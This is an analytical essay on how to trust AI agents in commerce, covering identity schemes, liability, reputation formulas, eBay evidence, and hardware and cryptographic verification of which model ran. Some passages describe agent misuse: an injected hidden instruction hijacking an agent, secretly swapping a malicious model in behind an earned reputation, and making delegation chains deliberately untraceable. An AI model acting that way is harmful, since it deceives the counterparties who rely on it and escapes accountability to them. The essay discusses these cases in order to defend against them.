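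odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if trustworthy) / P(evidence if untrustworthy).

If nine in ten trustworthy agents use one of the three model families, and so do nine in ten untrustworthy ones, the ratio of the two rates is 1, and learning that an agent uses one of them doesn't change the odds that it is trustworthy. Using a well-known model is still evidence that an agent's Portuguese is good, but it is hardly evidence that the agent will keep information confidential.

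Two agents built on the same platform and models can differ in whether they need approval to act. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, supported only OpenAI's models at the time of the Index. By default its agents ask for approval before they act, but a business can also set them to start automatically and work in the background without approval. A counterparty that knows only the platform and the model can't tell which kind of agent it is dealing with.

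Staufer and colleagues conclude that an agent's safety-critical behaviour comes from its planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from its model. Yet only four of the 30 agents they studied had their own system card (a developer's report on tests and risks), and for 23 they found no information on testing by outsiders. A buyer who trusts one of these agents because of its model is therefore relying mostly on tests of the model rather than of the whole agent.

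### What governments and companies did in 2026

Governments have moved towards traceable identity, but they seldom treat it as sufficient. At an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026, researchers, companies and public institutes worked on ten principles for managing agents. One of them, traceable identity, calls for each agent to have a unique identifier and credentials that are limited in scope and duration and can't be passed to another agent. Counterparties could then check whom they are dealing with, investigators could trace an action to those responsible, and somebody could step in when an agent malfunctions. The other nine principles include audit logs and monitoring while agents run, which would hardly be necessary if knowing the responsible party were enough.

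China is building a more centralised system. One of its national standards committees is developing a series called Agent Interconnection, with separate projects for identity codes and identity management. The standards are to cover identifiers both for a software package and for each running instance, a distinction the IETF's specialists were still debating in November. China's internet regulator also wants a central registry where people can look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates, a list that does not include the agent's past dealings.

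Estonia plans to issue AI agents identity codes that could limit an agent to, for example, viewing data or preparing a payment up to a fixed amount, according to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026). Prime Minister Kristen Michal said it must be clear who is acting for whom and "who is ultimately responsible". Ilves (2026) argues in *Built for Delegation* that the plan only extends Estonia's existing system of delegated authority to agents and grants them no rights or legal personhood, contrary to some headlines.

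An agent in Estonia currently has to borrow a person's entire digital identity to act, as the Croatian magazine Bug's *Estonija prva u svijetu uvodi digitalni ID za AI agente* explains. Bug also notes that Michal gave no starting date and did not explain who would be liable when an agent with its own ID code makes a mistake. The liability question matters most for the view that identity is enough.

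Among companies, Delta comes closest to relying on a known person. In *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents*, Shaikh reports that Bastian, Delta's chief executive, told Bloomberg, "We understand who Lisa is, not who Lisa's agent is." Lisa has an account, so Delta can hold her responsible whichever agent she uses. Even so, Bastian said that Delta would allow only actions it knows she wants, such as checking in. He also described the number of agents as quite modest so far, so the policy has had little testing.

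United requires AI agents to have written permission before using its site, whoever runs them, even though its terms give it several parties to hold responsible. Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* reports that, under the terms adopted on 11 November, anyone who uses an agent on the site accepts the terms on behalf of the user, the agent's operator and the person for whom the agent acts. Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* adds that the ban applies even when the traveller supervises the agent, and that United says it will cancel bookings by unauthorised agents without notice.

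Some of United's reasons for the ban have little to do with knowing whom to hold responsible. It worries about unintended purchases, which an honest customer's agent can make too. It also says that a person must confirm at check-in that the bags contain no banned items, and no certificate for the agent can replace that. United may also have a commercial motive. The analyst Henry Harteveldt told CBS News (*United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*) that the airline doesn't want another powerful intermediary between itself and its customers. So the ban is weaker evidence against trusting identified customers than it first appears.

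A famous developer doesn't settle the matter either. Amazon and Walmart both know who Meta is, but The Indian Express' *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform* reports that Amazon has blocked Meta's agent Muse while Walmart has partnered with it.

### Responsibility along a chain

The main objection to this view concerns jobs that pass through many agents. Arbel and colleagues tell a story set in 2030, in which a man accepts his phone's offer to speed up his home internet. A Claude agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a GPT service and sends out cheap Qwen agents, which ask a crowd-sourced mapping service for help. Three months later the FBI comes to his door because his home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The logs show that something calling itself a Claude agent approved the route, but nobody says the agent is theirs, and the Qwen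 agents no longer exist.

The victim in this story can easily name the companies that made the models, but can't establish which agent did what, or for whom. Arbel and colleagues expect people to make this harder on purpose. Anyone who runs an agent risks liability and would, other things being equal, prefer its actions to be hard to trace. Starting another copy of a model is also far easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a sham company.

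Suppose the exporter has a 50% chance of proving a leak by the bureau and collecting. If each hand-off to another operator multiplies that chance by 0.6, it falls to 30% for the proofreading agent's operator and 18% for an operator hired by the proofreader, which is below the 20% needed for the €40 precaution to pay off. This third operator may therefore have no financial reason to be careful, even if it is as easy to identify as the bureau.

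One answer is to make the bureau liable for everyone it brings in, as a building contractor often is for its subcontractors. The exporter would then need to know only the bureau, and the bureau would have to vet the proofreader. I think this is the best reply defenders of the view have. But the bureau would charge for the extra risk, and it can't pay more than it owns.

An agent with no owner is a harder case. It might keep running on rented servers, paying its bills from a digital wallet, after its operator has died or dissolved the company. A defender of the view can say that the exporter should refuse to deal with such an agent, since there is nobody to hold accountable. That works as long as the exporter can tell that the agent has no owner, but a certificate issued last year may still be valid after the company behind it has closed.

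### A company that AIs run

Arbel and colleagues agree that every action by an AI should be traceable to a human, which they call "thin" identity, but they doubt that this is enough. The human may be abroad, bankrupt or impossible to find, and even a careful and solvent owner can't watch every decision without losing the benefit of having an agent. They compare relying on thin identity alone to a legal system that could punish Walmart for an employee's violence but could never punish the employee. They therefore also want "thick" identity, which means identifying lasting AI units with coherent goals of their own, so that penalties reach whatever made the decision.

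They propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose who they are, and a sale would take effect only once it was on the public record. An AI manager would hold the A-corp's secret key and issue narrower permissions to other AIs, such as permission to spend up to $100.

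If the translation agent worked for an A-corp, the exporter would check that the promise to delete the contracts was signed with the A-corp's key. It wouldn't matter how many copies of the agent had handled them. Any act under the key would legally be the A-corp's own, so the A-corp could not argue that a subagent had exceeded its authority. The exporter could sue the A-corp for its assets and use the signatures to identify its owners.

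An A-corp's owners would normally lose only what they had invested. Courts could make them pay more if they had underfunded it, used it for fraud or mixed its money with their own. Arbel and colleagues defend limited liability partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps, and they are open to stricter rules if it fails.

The proposal also relies on AIs responding to the threat of losing money. An agent needs computing power and funds for almost any goal, so an AI manager should avoid lawsuits that would drain them, even if it cares nothing for the law. Badly run A-corps would go broke and disappear. Hu and colleagues are much more doubtful that agents respond to sanctions. Arbel and colleagues answer that an agent needn't feel a penalty as long as it accounts for the penalty when it plans. This is plausible for a capable agent that learns of the risk, but less so for one that a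 hidden instruction has hijacked.

Companies with too little capital are a more familiar danger. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case that Arbel and colleagues cite, a taxi owner divided his fleet among ten corporations, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court would not make him pay personally on those facts alone. An operator could divide its agents among A-corps in the same way. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital costs to discourage this, but whether they do depends on how high lawmakers set them. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because he expects them to be useful mainly for crime.

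An A-corp would thus largely solve the problem of having no one to sue, but the exporter would still have to find out how much money it held.

### Losses too small or too distant to sue over

Even a solvent and fully identified operator has little to fear from a customer who won't sue. If a lawsuit costs €3,000 and the exporter wants back the €1,400 it paid for a useless translation, it will probably write off the money. A dishonest operator could exploit this by overcharging 10,000 customers €50 each, taking €500,000 without giving any one of them a reason to hire a lawyer. In the earlier formula, *p* is close to zero for each of these losses, even though the customers know who cheated them.

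Distance raises the cost further. The exporter may have to sue in a foreign court, in a language it doesn't know, and then find assets there. Agents make cross-border deals more common because they can search the whole world for the best price in seconds.

The law has ways to deal with small claims. Customers can sue as a group, a regulator can act for all of them, and a card network can reverse a payment without a trial. The European Union has a simplified procedure for cross-border claims of up to €5,000. A stake the operator deposited in advance could also pay out without a lawsuit. Most of these remedies work best when the customer can show that it was overcharged or never got what it ordered. They help much less when an exporter suspects a leak but can't prove where it happened.

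## The case that a track record is needed as well

When a dishonest operator cheats 10,000 customers out of €50 each, they won't hire lawyers, but they can leave a rating in seconds. If only one in a hundred complained, later customers would find a hundred complaints before hiring that operator. Ratings can therefore punish misconduct when each customer's loss is too small to take to court.

People who want a track record as well as an identity agree that the exporter should know whom it could sue, but they object that a good bureau and a bad one can have the same certificate. Suppose two bureaus are registered, solvent and certified by the same chamber of commerce. One gets a clause wrong in one contract out of 200, the other in one out of ten. An exporter that sees only the certificates will probably choose by price, and the careless bureau may well be cheaper. *Reputation as Community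 Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the certificates that secure web services, which establish who runs a service but not how well it performs.

The threat of a lawsuit gives the careless bureau a reason to improve, but the bureau may not know how. The exporter also wouldn't learn which bureau it had picked until the damage was done.

### The two jobs of reputation

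In a survey of online rating systems, Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd (2007) describe two effects of reputation. It helps others decide whether to deal with a party, and it gives that party an incentive to behave well. Reputation therefore helps the exporter find the better bureau and makes whichever bureau it picks more careful, because the bureau would lose future orders after a bad rating.

Theorists have studied these two uses of a record separately. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (Wang, Hang and Singh, 2014) assumes that an agent treats all customers alike and that rewards and penalties don't affect how trustworthy it is. A record can then separate good agents from bad ones but can't improve any of them. *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* assumes that buyers already know each seller's costs and ability, so a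 record is useful only for getting sellers to make an effort. The translation bureau probably falls between these cases. Its choice of model largely determines the quality of its Portuguese, but it decides every month how much to spend on checking the work.

The second job doesn't require the agent to care about its rating, as long as the bureau does and whitewashing is difficult.

### Google DeepMind's proposal

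Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish reputation from trust in their framework for delegation, published in February 2026. They define reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a private threshold that the delegating agent sets for the task at hand. An agent with a good reputation can therefore still fall below the threshold for a risky task.

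The exporter's threshold is easy to work out. Let *G* be what it gains if the job goes well and *L* what it loses if the job goes badly. Hiring the agent pays if the chance of a good outcome is greater than

*L* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose the exporter gains €600 by using the translation agent instead of its usual translator. A botched brochure would cost it €1,000, so it should require a success rate above 62.5%. For contracts, where a leak would cost €20,000, it should require more than 97%.

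An agent's record also affects how much freedom it gets. Under what Tomašev and colleagues call graduated authority, agents with low trust face mandatory oversight and caps on transaction value, while agents with a high reputation work with little intervention. The purchasing agent might start a new translator on jobs under €200 and have an employee read the results, then raise the limit and drop the checks as good results come in. The exporter would then spend less on checking. If the translator's score fell suddenly, the system would immediately cancel its access and that of any agent it had brought in.

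Tomašev and colleagues would give an agent standing permissions for routine, reversible work if its reputation score were high enough. In areas such as healthcare, they want access to last only as long as the task, however good the agent's record, with a person's approval where appropriate.

The framework includes several ways to keep the record. A ledger that nobody can rewrite could store whether the agent finished each job, met the deadline and satisfied the customer. Other agents could sign credentials for particular skills, such as translating legal documents. Raters could also score how the agent worked, including how clearly it explained itself and whether it followed safety rules. No market has yet tried the whole framework.

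### From past outcomes to an estimate

To compare a record with a threshold, the purchasing agent has to turn it into a probability. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, give a standard method. Before seeing any outcomes, it treats every success rate *x* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *r* good and *s* bad outcomes, the probability density of *x* is proportional to *x*ʳ(1 − *x*)ˢ. This is a beta distribution, and its mean is the estimated chance that the next job will go well:

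(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

An agent with 48 good jobs and 2 bad ones gets 49/52, or 94%, which is enough for the brochure but not for the contracts. The estimate is slightly below the raw average of 96% because the formula adds one imaginary good job and one imaginary bad one to every record. These hardly affect a long record, but an agent whose only job was good gets 2/3 instead of 100%. An agent with no record gets 1/2.

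The mean doesn't show how much evidence supports it. As Wang and colleagues point out, one good outcome in two and 100 in 200 both give 50%, but the second record deserves much more confidence. The standard deviation of *x* is about 22 percentage points after two jobs and 3.5 points after 200.

The plain formula also gives the same estimate whatever the order of the outcomes. Jøsang and Ismail note that an agent's behaviour may change, which makes old feedback misleading, so they add a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1 and weight the *i*-th of *n* outcomes by λⁿ⁻ⁱ. With λ = 0.9, the latest job has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. The agent's estimate is then 92% if its two failures were its first two jobs, and 76% if they were its last two.

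Forgetting throws away evidence, though. With λ = 0.9, an agent's whole record never counts for more than ten jobs, so even an agent that has never failed can't score above 11/12, or 92%, which is short of the exporter's 97% threshold for contracts. With a λ closer to 1, good agents could reach the threshold, but the purchasing agent would be slower to notice one that had got worse. Wang and colleagues propose setting the rate of forgetting automatically, according to how much the agent's behaviour has varied.

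Without forgetting, the formula assumes that the agent's chance of success is the same on every job, including the next one. Forgetting relaxes that assumption, but the next job must still resemble the recent ones, and it may not if the bureau has just replaced the model. Jøsang and Ismail also assume that agents are authenticated and can't change their identities, so a track record can only supplement the identity check.

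Chard and colleagues use a version of the formula in Cairn, a service where agents rate tools, data sources and other agents. Cairn discounts ratings by age, with a half-life of three days. After a month without new ratings, the record of 50 jobs would count for about a twentieth of one new job. That may suit a web service that can break at any hour, but a translation bureau that closed for August would lose almost all of its record. In simulations with faulty agents whose true accuracy never changed, Cairn's scores differed from that accuracy by 0.017 on average. The formula therefore works well when its main assumption holds and the raters are honest.

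What people or agents are rating also matters. Chard and colleagues had an AI model judge three comments by each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The quality of an agent's comments had almost no correlation with its karma, the score that the network displays (*r* = 0.02). A customer who used karma as a track record would have learned which agents were popular but not which ones wrote better comments.

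### What ratings did on eBay

Ratings have a longer history in markets between people, and eBay is the best-studied case. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports a field experiment with a postcard dealer who had more than 2,000 positive ratings and one negative. The dealer put together matched pairs of vintage postcard lots. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his own name and the other under one of seven new names with no history. He gave the same service under every name and listed the two lots in different weeks so that buyers wouldn't notice the match.

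Over 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established name, or about $1.23 on a typical $14.99 lot. The dealer sold 63% of the lots under that name and 56% under the new ones. The price effect was only just statistically significant by the usual standard, and loyal customers may account for some of it. People who had rated the dealer before the experiment made up 24% of the bidding on lots under his established name, compared with 11% on the others.

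In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues gave some of the new names one or two negative ratings and compared them with clean ones over 35 pairs. The bad ratings had no measurable effect. This was probably a mistake by the buyers. In earlier eBay data on sellers with only 5 to 20 positive ratings, 2.5% of sales went badly if the seller had one previous complaint, compared with 0.71% if the seller had none. The record was useful, but buyers had to click through to see it, because eBay then showed only positives minus negatives next to each item.

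The experiment shows how buyers treat a record, but not whether records make sellers behave better, since the same careful dealer sold under every name. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) followed the histories of eBay sellers. A seller's sales grew by 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week afterwards, so sellers had a reason to avoid that first rating. Later negative ratings did much less damage, and they arrived 25% faster than the first. One possible reason is that sellers took less care once their record was no longer clean.

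Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and that sellers got more negative ratings than usual just before they left. Some may have cheated their last customers because they were leaving anyway, though others may have left because business had gone badly.

Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) provide more direct evidence for the second job. They studied what happened on eBay when buyers' ratings became less biased. Buyers grew more satisfied, but the number of sellers leaving didn't rise, so the most likely explanation is that the existing sellers behaved better.

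Agents could have fuller records than people on eBay, where only about half of buyers left a rating. Cairn can have a small AI model write a rating after each use of a tool, at negligible cost. According to Chard and colleagues, earlier reputation systems for web services never got past prototypes because too few users wrote ratings.

### Agents with no record

One objection is that a new agent can't build a record because customers won't hire it without one. The Beta formula makes this worse if customers look only at the estimate, because a newcomer gets 50%, the same as an agent that has failed on 25 of 50 jobs. Cairn reports a confidence level with each score so that customers can tell an unknown agent from a mediocre one.

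Customers can also do harm by refusing every agent below a fixed score. Chard and colleagues simulated a market that included some agents that always answered wrongly, and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the scores identified them. The result was 0.94 when customers chose agents in proportion to their scores, but 0.07 when they used a cut-off, because rejected agents got no more jobs and so no more ratings. For the same reason, a good agent that had bad luck early on would be unable to raise its score.

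References can help a newcomer. If the exporter has never used the translation agent, it can ask a shipping company that has. Wang and colleagues show how to discount the reference according to how much the exporter trusts the referee. Say the exporter puts 80% belief in the shipping company's references, and the shipping company reports 90% belief in the translation agent, 5% disbelief and 5% uncertainty. The exporter multiplies the reported belief and disbelief by 0.8, which gives 72% belief and 4% disbelief, and treats the remaining 24% as uncertainty. Lower trust in the referee therefore makes the exporter less sure about the agent but doesn't give it a reason to distrust the agent.

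After the job, the exporter compares the reference with the result and updates its trust in the referee. A referee who was wrong but admitted to having little evidence loses less trust than one who claimed to be certain. When several referees agree, the exporter can add up their evidence, but only if they formed their opinions independently.

Trial jobs are another way for a newcomer to earn trust. By the Beta formula, it needs one flawless job to pass the exporter's threshold for brochures and 33 in a row to pass the one for contracts. No human translator would agree to 33 trials, but an agent could finish them in an afternoon. The exporter could change the names and prices in old contracts that it has already had translated, then compare the agent's translations with the existing ones. This would test the agent's Portuguese well but would barely test its discretion, since nobody would have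 a reason to leak invented prices.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) suggest in *AgentReputation* that newcomers could be given sandboxed first jobs or demonstration tasks, or be asked for a larger stake, and say that researchers still have to find the right balance. Whatever the method, some of the burden falls on honest newcomers. The postcard dealer earned less under his new names, even though he gave the same good service. Resnick and colleagues explain that buyers have to put newcomers at some disadvantage when sellers can easily escape a bad reputation by changing their names.

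### Easy jobs and hard ones

A genuine record can also mislead. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, partly from earlier honest sales.

Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback on expensive transactions. Suppose the translation agent's 48 good jobs were brochures and its two bad ones were contracts worth ten times as much. If each brochure counts as a tenth of a job, *r* is 4.8 and *s* is 2, and the estimate falls from 94% to 66%. But the price of a job doesn't show what skills it takes, so an expensive brochure would get more weight without being better evidence that the agent can translate contracts.

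Chishti and colleagues would keep a separate record for each kind of task. In their example, a customer needs a security audit of a program that handles $10 million. One agent has done 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, and ten security audits that only automated scanners checked. Another has done 50 debugging jobs, and 30 security audits that experts checked by hand, with an 85% success rate. A single overall score would favour the first agent. Chishti and colleagues would ignore the debugging, give expert checks more weight than automated ones, and choose the second.

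The exporter should care just as much about who checked the translations. A five-star rating from a bilingual lawyer is good evidence that a translation is accurate, but a customer who can't read Portuguese can judge little more than whether the file arrived on time.

Splitting up a record leaves less evidence in each part. If the translation agent has done twelve contracts without a mistake, the formula gives 13/14, or 93%, close to the 94% for the agent with 50 jobs. But the standard deviation is about twice as large, at 6.6 percentage points instead of 3.2. A market that kept separate records for every language, document type and industry would have thousands of agents with only two or three ratings each in any category. So a market would have to use fairly broad categories and accept that some jobs in each were harder than others.

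### The advantage of established agents

Ratings also favour agents that already have them. If customers always pick the highest score, an agent with 94% gets every job, and a better newcomer never gets the 16 flawless jobs it would need to overtake it. If customers instead chose in proportion to scores, the newcomer, at 50%, would get about a third of the jobs that the two compete for. That is reasonable for brochures, but an exporter with confidential contracts would be risking its secrets to give other customers information about the newcomer, so it will probably stick with the established agent.

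Some of this advantage has to remain, because reputation can't serve its second purpose if a good record earns nothing. Resnick and colleagues note that a good record must bring in at least what it cost to build. The 8% premium on eBay was modest. Discounting old ratings also limits the advantage, since an established agent has to keep earning its score.

The advantage is harder to defend when it belongs to the marketplace. If the bureau's 400 jobs appear only on one platform's listing, the bureau loses its record when it moves to another, so the platform can charge it higher fees. Signed credentials that the agent carries with it, or a public registry, would avoid this. ERC-8004, a proposed standard with registries running on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026, lets agents register an identity, collect feedback from other agents and request independent checks of their work. Any marketplace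 can read the results. However, according to research that *AgentValve* (2026) cites, the feedback rarely comes with evidence that the two parties ever dealt with each other.

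## The case that the running system must be verified and constrained

Even if every rating in a registry came from a real customer, the ratings could describe a model the agent no longer uses. If the bureau moves its translation agent to a cheaper model, the agent keeps its certificate and its ratings, so the purchasing agent will still see an average of 4.8 over 400 jobs that the old model did.

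The bureau may have meant no harm. Hu and colleagues call such a change "config-swap laundering" and say it is routine in cloud services, where providers update models without notice. An operator can also do it on purpose. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who registers a valid identifier, builds up a high reputation and then secretly swaps in a malicious model.

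Hu and colleagues explain the problem by distinguishing an agent's container from its configuration. The container is whatever carries the agent's name, such as a web address, a wallet or a registry entry. The configuration determines what the agent does, but most identity schemes attach to the container. ERC-8004, for example, ties an agent's feedback to a wallet address, and the operator can replace everything behind that address. Other researchers have compared agent identifiers to aircraft tail numbers. Hu and colleagues reply that modifying an airframe leaves physical traces and requires a new certificate, whereas an operator can rewrite an agent's instructions without outsiders noticing.

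### Eight conditions and four features

Hu and colleagues go much further, concluding from this gap that reputation can't work for language-model agents at all. They collect eight conditions that a reputation system needs and argue that four features of agents break them.

- **Exchangeable parts.** An operator can replace the model, instructions, tools or memory separately. After enough replacements, there may be no definite answer to whether it is still the same agent.
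- **Changeable persona.** The character that a model presents depends on text that anyone with access can rewrite. In research that Hu and colleagues cite, assigning a persona made the same model up to six times as toxic.
- **Detachable memory.** Hu and colleagues imagine telling an agent that it has been to jail. It may express remorse and promise to reform, but the lesson disappears when the operator clears its context.
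- **Free copying.** An operator can delete a punished agent and start an identical one seconds later.

| Condition | What it means in the exporter's case | Features said to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The agent now answering is the one that customers rated | Exchangeable parts, free copying |
| Costly identity | A new name costs more than it is worth | Exchangeable parts, free copying |
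| Behavioural continuity | Good work last month makes good work tomorrow more likely | Exchangeable parts, changeable persona |
| Repeated dealings | The same agent will need customers again | Exchangeable parts, changeable persona |
| Observability | Customers can find out how the agent behaved | Exchangeable parts, changeable persona |
| Memory | Both the agent and its customers retain what happened | Detachable memory, free copying |
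| Sensitivity to sanctions | A bad rating hurts the agent and changes its conduct | Detachable memory, free copying |
| Social learning | Other agents see the punishment and behave better | Detachable memory, free copying |

Confidential work already poses a problem for reputation, because customers seldom learn of a leak. Hu and colleagues cite a model by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund in which cooperation lasts only if *q* > *c*/*b*, where *q* is the chance of knowing the other party's reputation, *c* is the cost of helping and *b* is the benefit to the party that receives help. Because leaks are so rarely discovered, *q* is low for confidentiality even when it is high for punctuality.

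Hu and colleagues trace all eight conditions to the human body, which persists, suffers and can't be copied. Their title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has several personality states with gaps in memory between them. Courts still disagree about when one such state is responsible for what another did. On this view, an agent is a harder case because its successive configurations don't share a body.

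Hu and colleagues also think ratings cause harm, because customers give riskier jobs to agents with high scores, blame moves from operators to a score that nobody is responsible for, and regulators feel less pressure to demand real controls.

### Reputation that belongs to the operator

Firms such as the translation bureau have no body either, yet they have reputations. Hu and colleagues answer that a corporation's reputation ultimately rests on people. Shareholders lose money, executives face prosecution and employees lose their jobs.

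Anyone who makes this reply concedes a lot, because the bureau's owners also lose money when its agent gets bad ratings. Most of the eight conditions look reasonable when applied to the bureau instead of the agent, since the bureau persists, keeps records, wants repeat business and can see what happens to its competitors. The doubtful ones are observability, the cost of a new name, and continuity, since the bureau's next model may be worse than its last.

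Hu and colleagues accept that holding operators accountable works for today's services, which have identifiable operators, but they expect it to fail as delegation chains lengthen and ownerless agents appear. This is a forecast about a market that services can influence. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national scheme in China in which a person accepts responsibility for an agent by deliberately linking its key to a verified identity. The scheme is voluntary, but services can demand the credential.

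Hu and colleagues also doubt that the success of marketplace reviews shows reputation would work for agents. They say that manufacturers are liable for defects and that their products are materially stable, whereas agents change silently and may have no clear owner. Yet the postcard dealer in the eBay experiment sold different cards every week, and buyers rated him rather than the cards. A restaurant's reviews likewise remain useful after the cook leaves, because the owner who hired the old cook also chose the new one. The bureau's 400 jobs are evidence of how carefully it picks and tests models, even if they are poor evidence about the model it installed last night.

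Whether an agent must feel a sanction depends on what its reputation is for. A reputation can inform buyers even if the agent feels nothing, just as a car model's breakdown record does. Hu and colleagues say that deterrence collapses unless exclusion hurts. But deterrence can also work through the bureau, which can respond to lost orders by removing a faulty tool, and this is probably more reliable than an agent's remorse. Hu and colleagues' objection is stronger for an agent that nobody controls.

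Hu and colleagues say that reputation cannot be a basis for moral trust in agents. They also make a weaker claim that is easier to defend, which is that updates and resets make reputation a less reliable basis for predicting an agent's behavior. The exporter only needs the prediction, and how much less reliable these changes make it is an empirical question.

Copying can even make reputation more useful. If fifty copies of the translation agent run the same configuration, each job by one copy is evidence about the other forty-nine, so their shared record grows faster than any human translator's. A marketplace can also stop all fifty by banning the configuration. But both benefits require the marketplace to know which configuration is running.

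### Attestation by hardware

A processor can report which software is running in a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware measures the software as it loads and signs the measurement with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. For an AI model, the purchasing agent would check one report for the virtual machine and another for the graphics processor (GPU). It would then compare the measurement with the one it expects for version 4.2 of the translation agent.

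The same hardware encrypts memory with keys that the hosting company never has. This encryption may matter more to the exporter than the report does, because the company's staff can't simply read the contracts while the agent is working on them.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the overhead of this protection at under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. But the exporter has to trust the chip makers. The survey adds that designers have defended mainly against software attacks, and have given up some resistance to physical attacks to keep the overhead low. That is a problem when the suspect is a hosting company that owns the machine. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) warns that shortcuts taken for speed can also badly break the security of such systems.

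The report covers the software present at launch. If the agent fetches its instructions from a database after launch, they aren't in the measurement unless the software also measures what it fetches. If the agent sends its text to a model on a laboratory's servers, the report covers the agent's code but not the model.

The measurement is also useless until someone has inspected the software it identifies. A translation agent can have a valid measurement even if one of its tools copies every document to an outside dictionary service.

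### Proofs of which model ran

With a zero-knowledge proof, the exporter could check which model answered without having to trust a chip maker. The model developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. After each answer, the provider computes a proof that the committed model produces this text from this prompt. The purchasing agent checks the proof against the commitment. The agent still has to trust the mathematics, the checking software, and whoever says that the commitment belongs to the advertised model.

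In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) considered such proofs practical only for models about the size of GPT-2, a 2019 model. Less than a year later, Anthropic and its partners released FlashProve and tested it on a model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that models process) is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. Computing the proof takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested.

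FlashProve proves less than its headline figures suggest. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that its default proof checks a single token, and that a reply the provider has cut short passes as a shorter reply. It also proves the output of a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, whereas ordinary services use rounded decimals. Small differences in rounding can change a word and everything after it. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's first choice at every token. A provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to get exact proofs. Anthropic released FlashProve as an unmaintained research prototype and hasn't announced any commercial use.

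Sable, Solberg's own system, proves every token of a reply, including the random choices and the decision to stop. For a model with 32 billion parameters, a proof covering 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU and costs 6.4 cents. The proof costs 41 to 50 times as much as the answer itself, but little compared with a legal translation. If a translation priced at €1,400 needed 25 such proofs, they would cost $1.60 in total and take about 39 minutes.

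Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, however. About 20,000 of them would reveal the weights of a secret model, so Solberg recommends the system for auditors of models whose weights are already public. The whole-number version also loses some accuracy, picking the same next token as the original model at 86.3% of positions.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to prove the ordinary calculation instead by checking random samples of it. If a provider cheats on a fraction σ of the work and the proof covers *k* random samples, the chance of catching it is

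1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ.

With σ = 0.5 and *k* = 105, a cheat passes with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that tried 2⁶⁴ times would have less than one chance in a trillion of passing. But Song's default settings guarantee nothing against a provider that cheats on slightly less than half of the work. Lowering the threshold to a tenth raises the number of samples for each of three kinds of check from 105 to 691. The method also locks in any hidden instructions without disclosing them, which would suit a bureau that regards its instructions as a trade secret. So far it is slow. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

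*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that opens only a sampled path through the network. The method generates a proof in milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an older complete proof of a model with 7 billion parameters.

### Verifiable execution traces

A proof about the model does not verify the rest of the agent. The hosting company could give the right model false search results, or discard its answer and send another. Grigor and colleagues cite cases in which developers impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain.

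Their framework, VET, begins with an Agent Identity Document, which lists the model, each tool, the procedures that build requests and read replies, and the method for checking each part. The agent's identifier is a hash of the whole document. If the bureau openly changes the model, the identifier changes and the old ratings no longer match. If the bureau changes it secretly, the checks on later outputs should fail.

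Each output comes with an execution trace, a record of the agent's steps with evidence for each. When the agent calls a laboratory's model over the internet, the evidence can be a Web Proof. To produce one, the agent's host and an independent notary jointly run the encrypted connection. Neither can complete it alone, and only the host can read the text. The notary signs a commitment to the conversation, and the host can then reveal the relevant parts to the exporter while hiding its passwords and secret instructions.

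In tests by Grigor and colleagues, notarising a call added between 16% and 77% to the time of a first message. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a direct call took 1.8 seconds and a notarised one 2.5 seconds. By the 32nd message in a conversation, a notarised call took 6.6 seconds, because the agent resends the whole conversation each time. Routing the calls through a trusted execution environment added at most about 20%, but that hardware then handles the text unencrypted. Notarisation is still fast enough for work that isn't urgent, such as a translation due the next morning.

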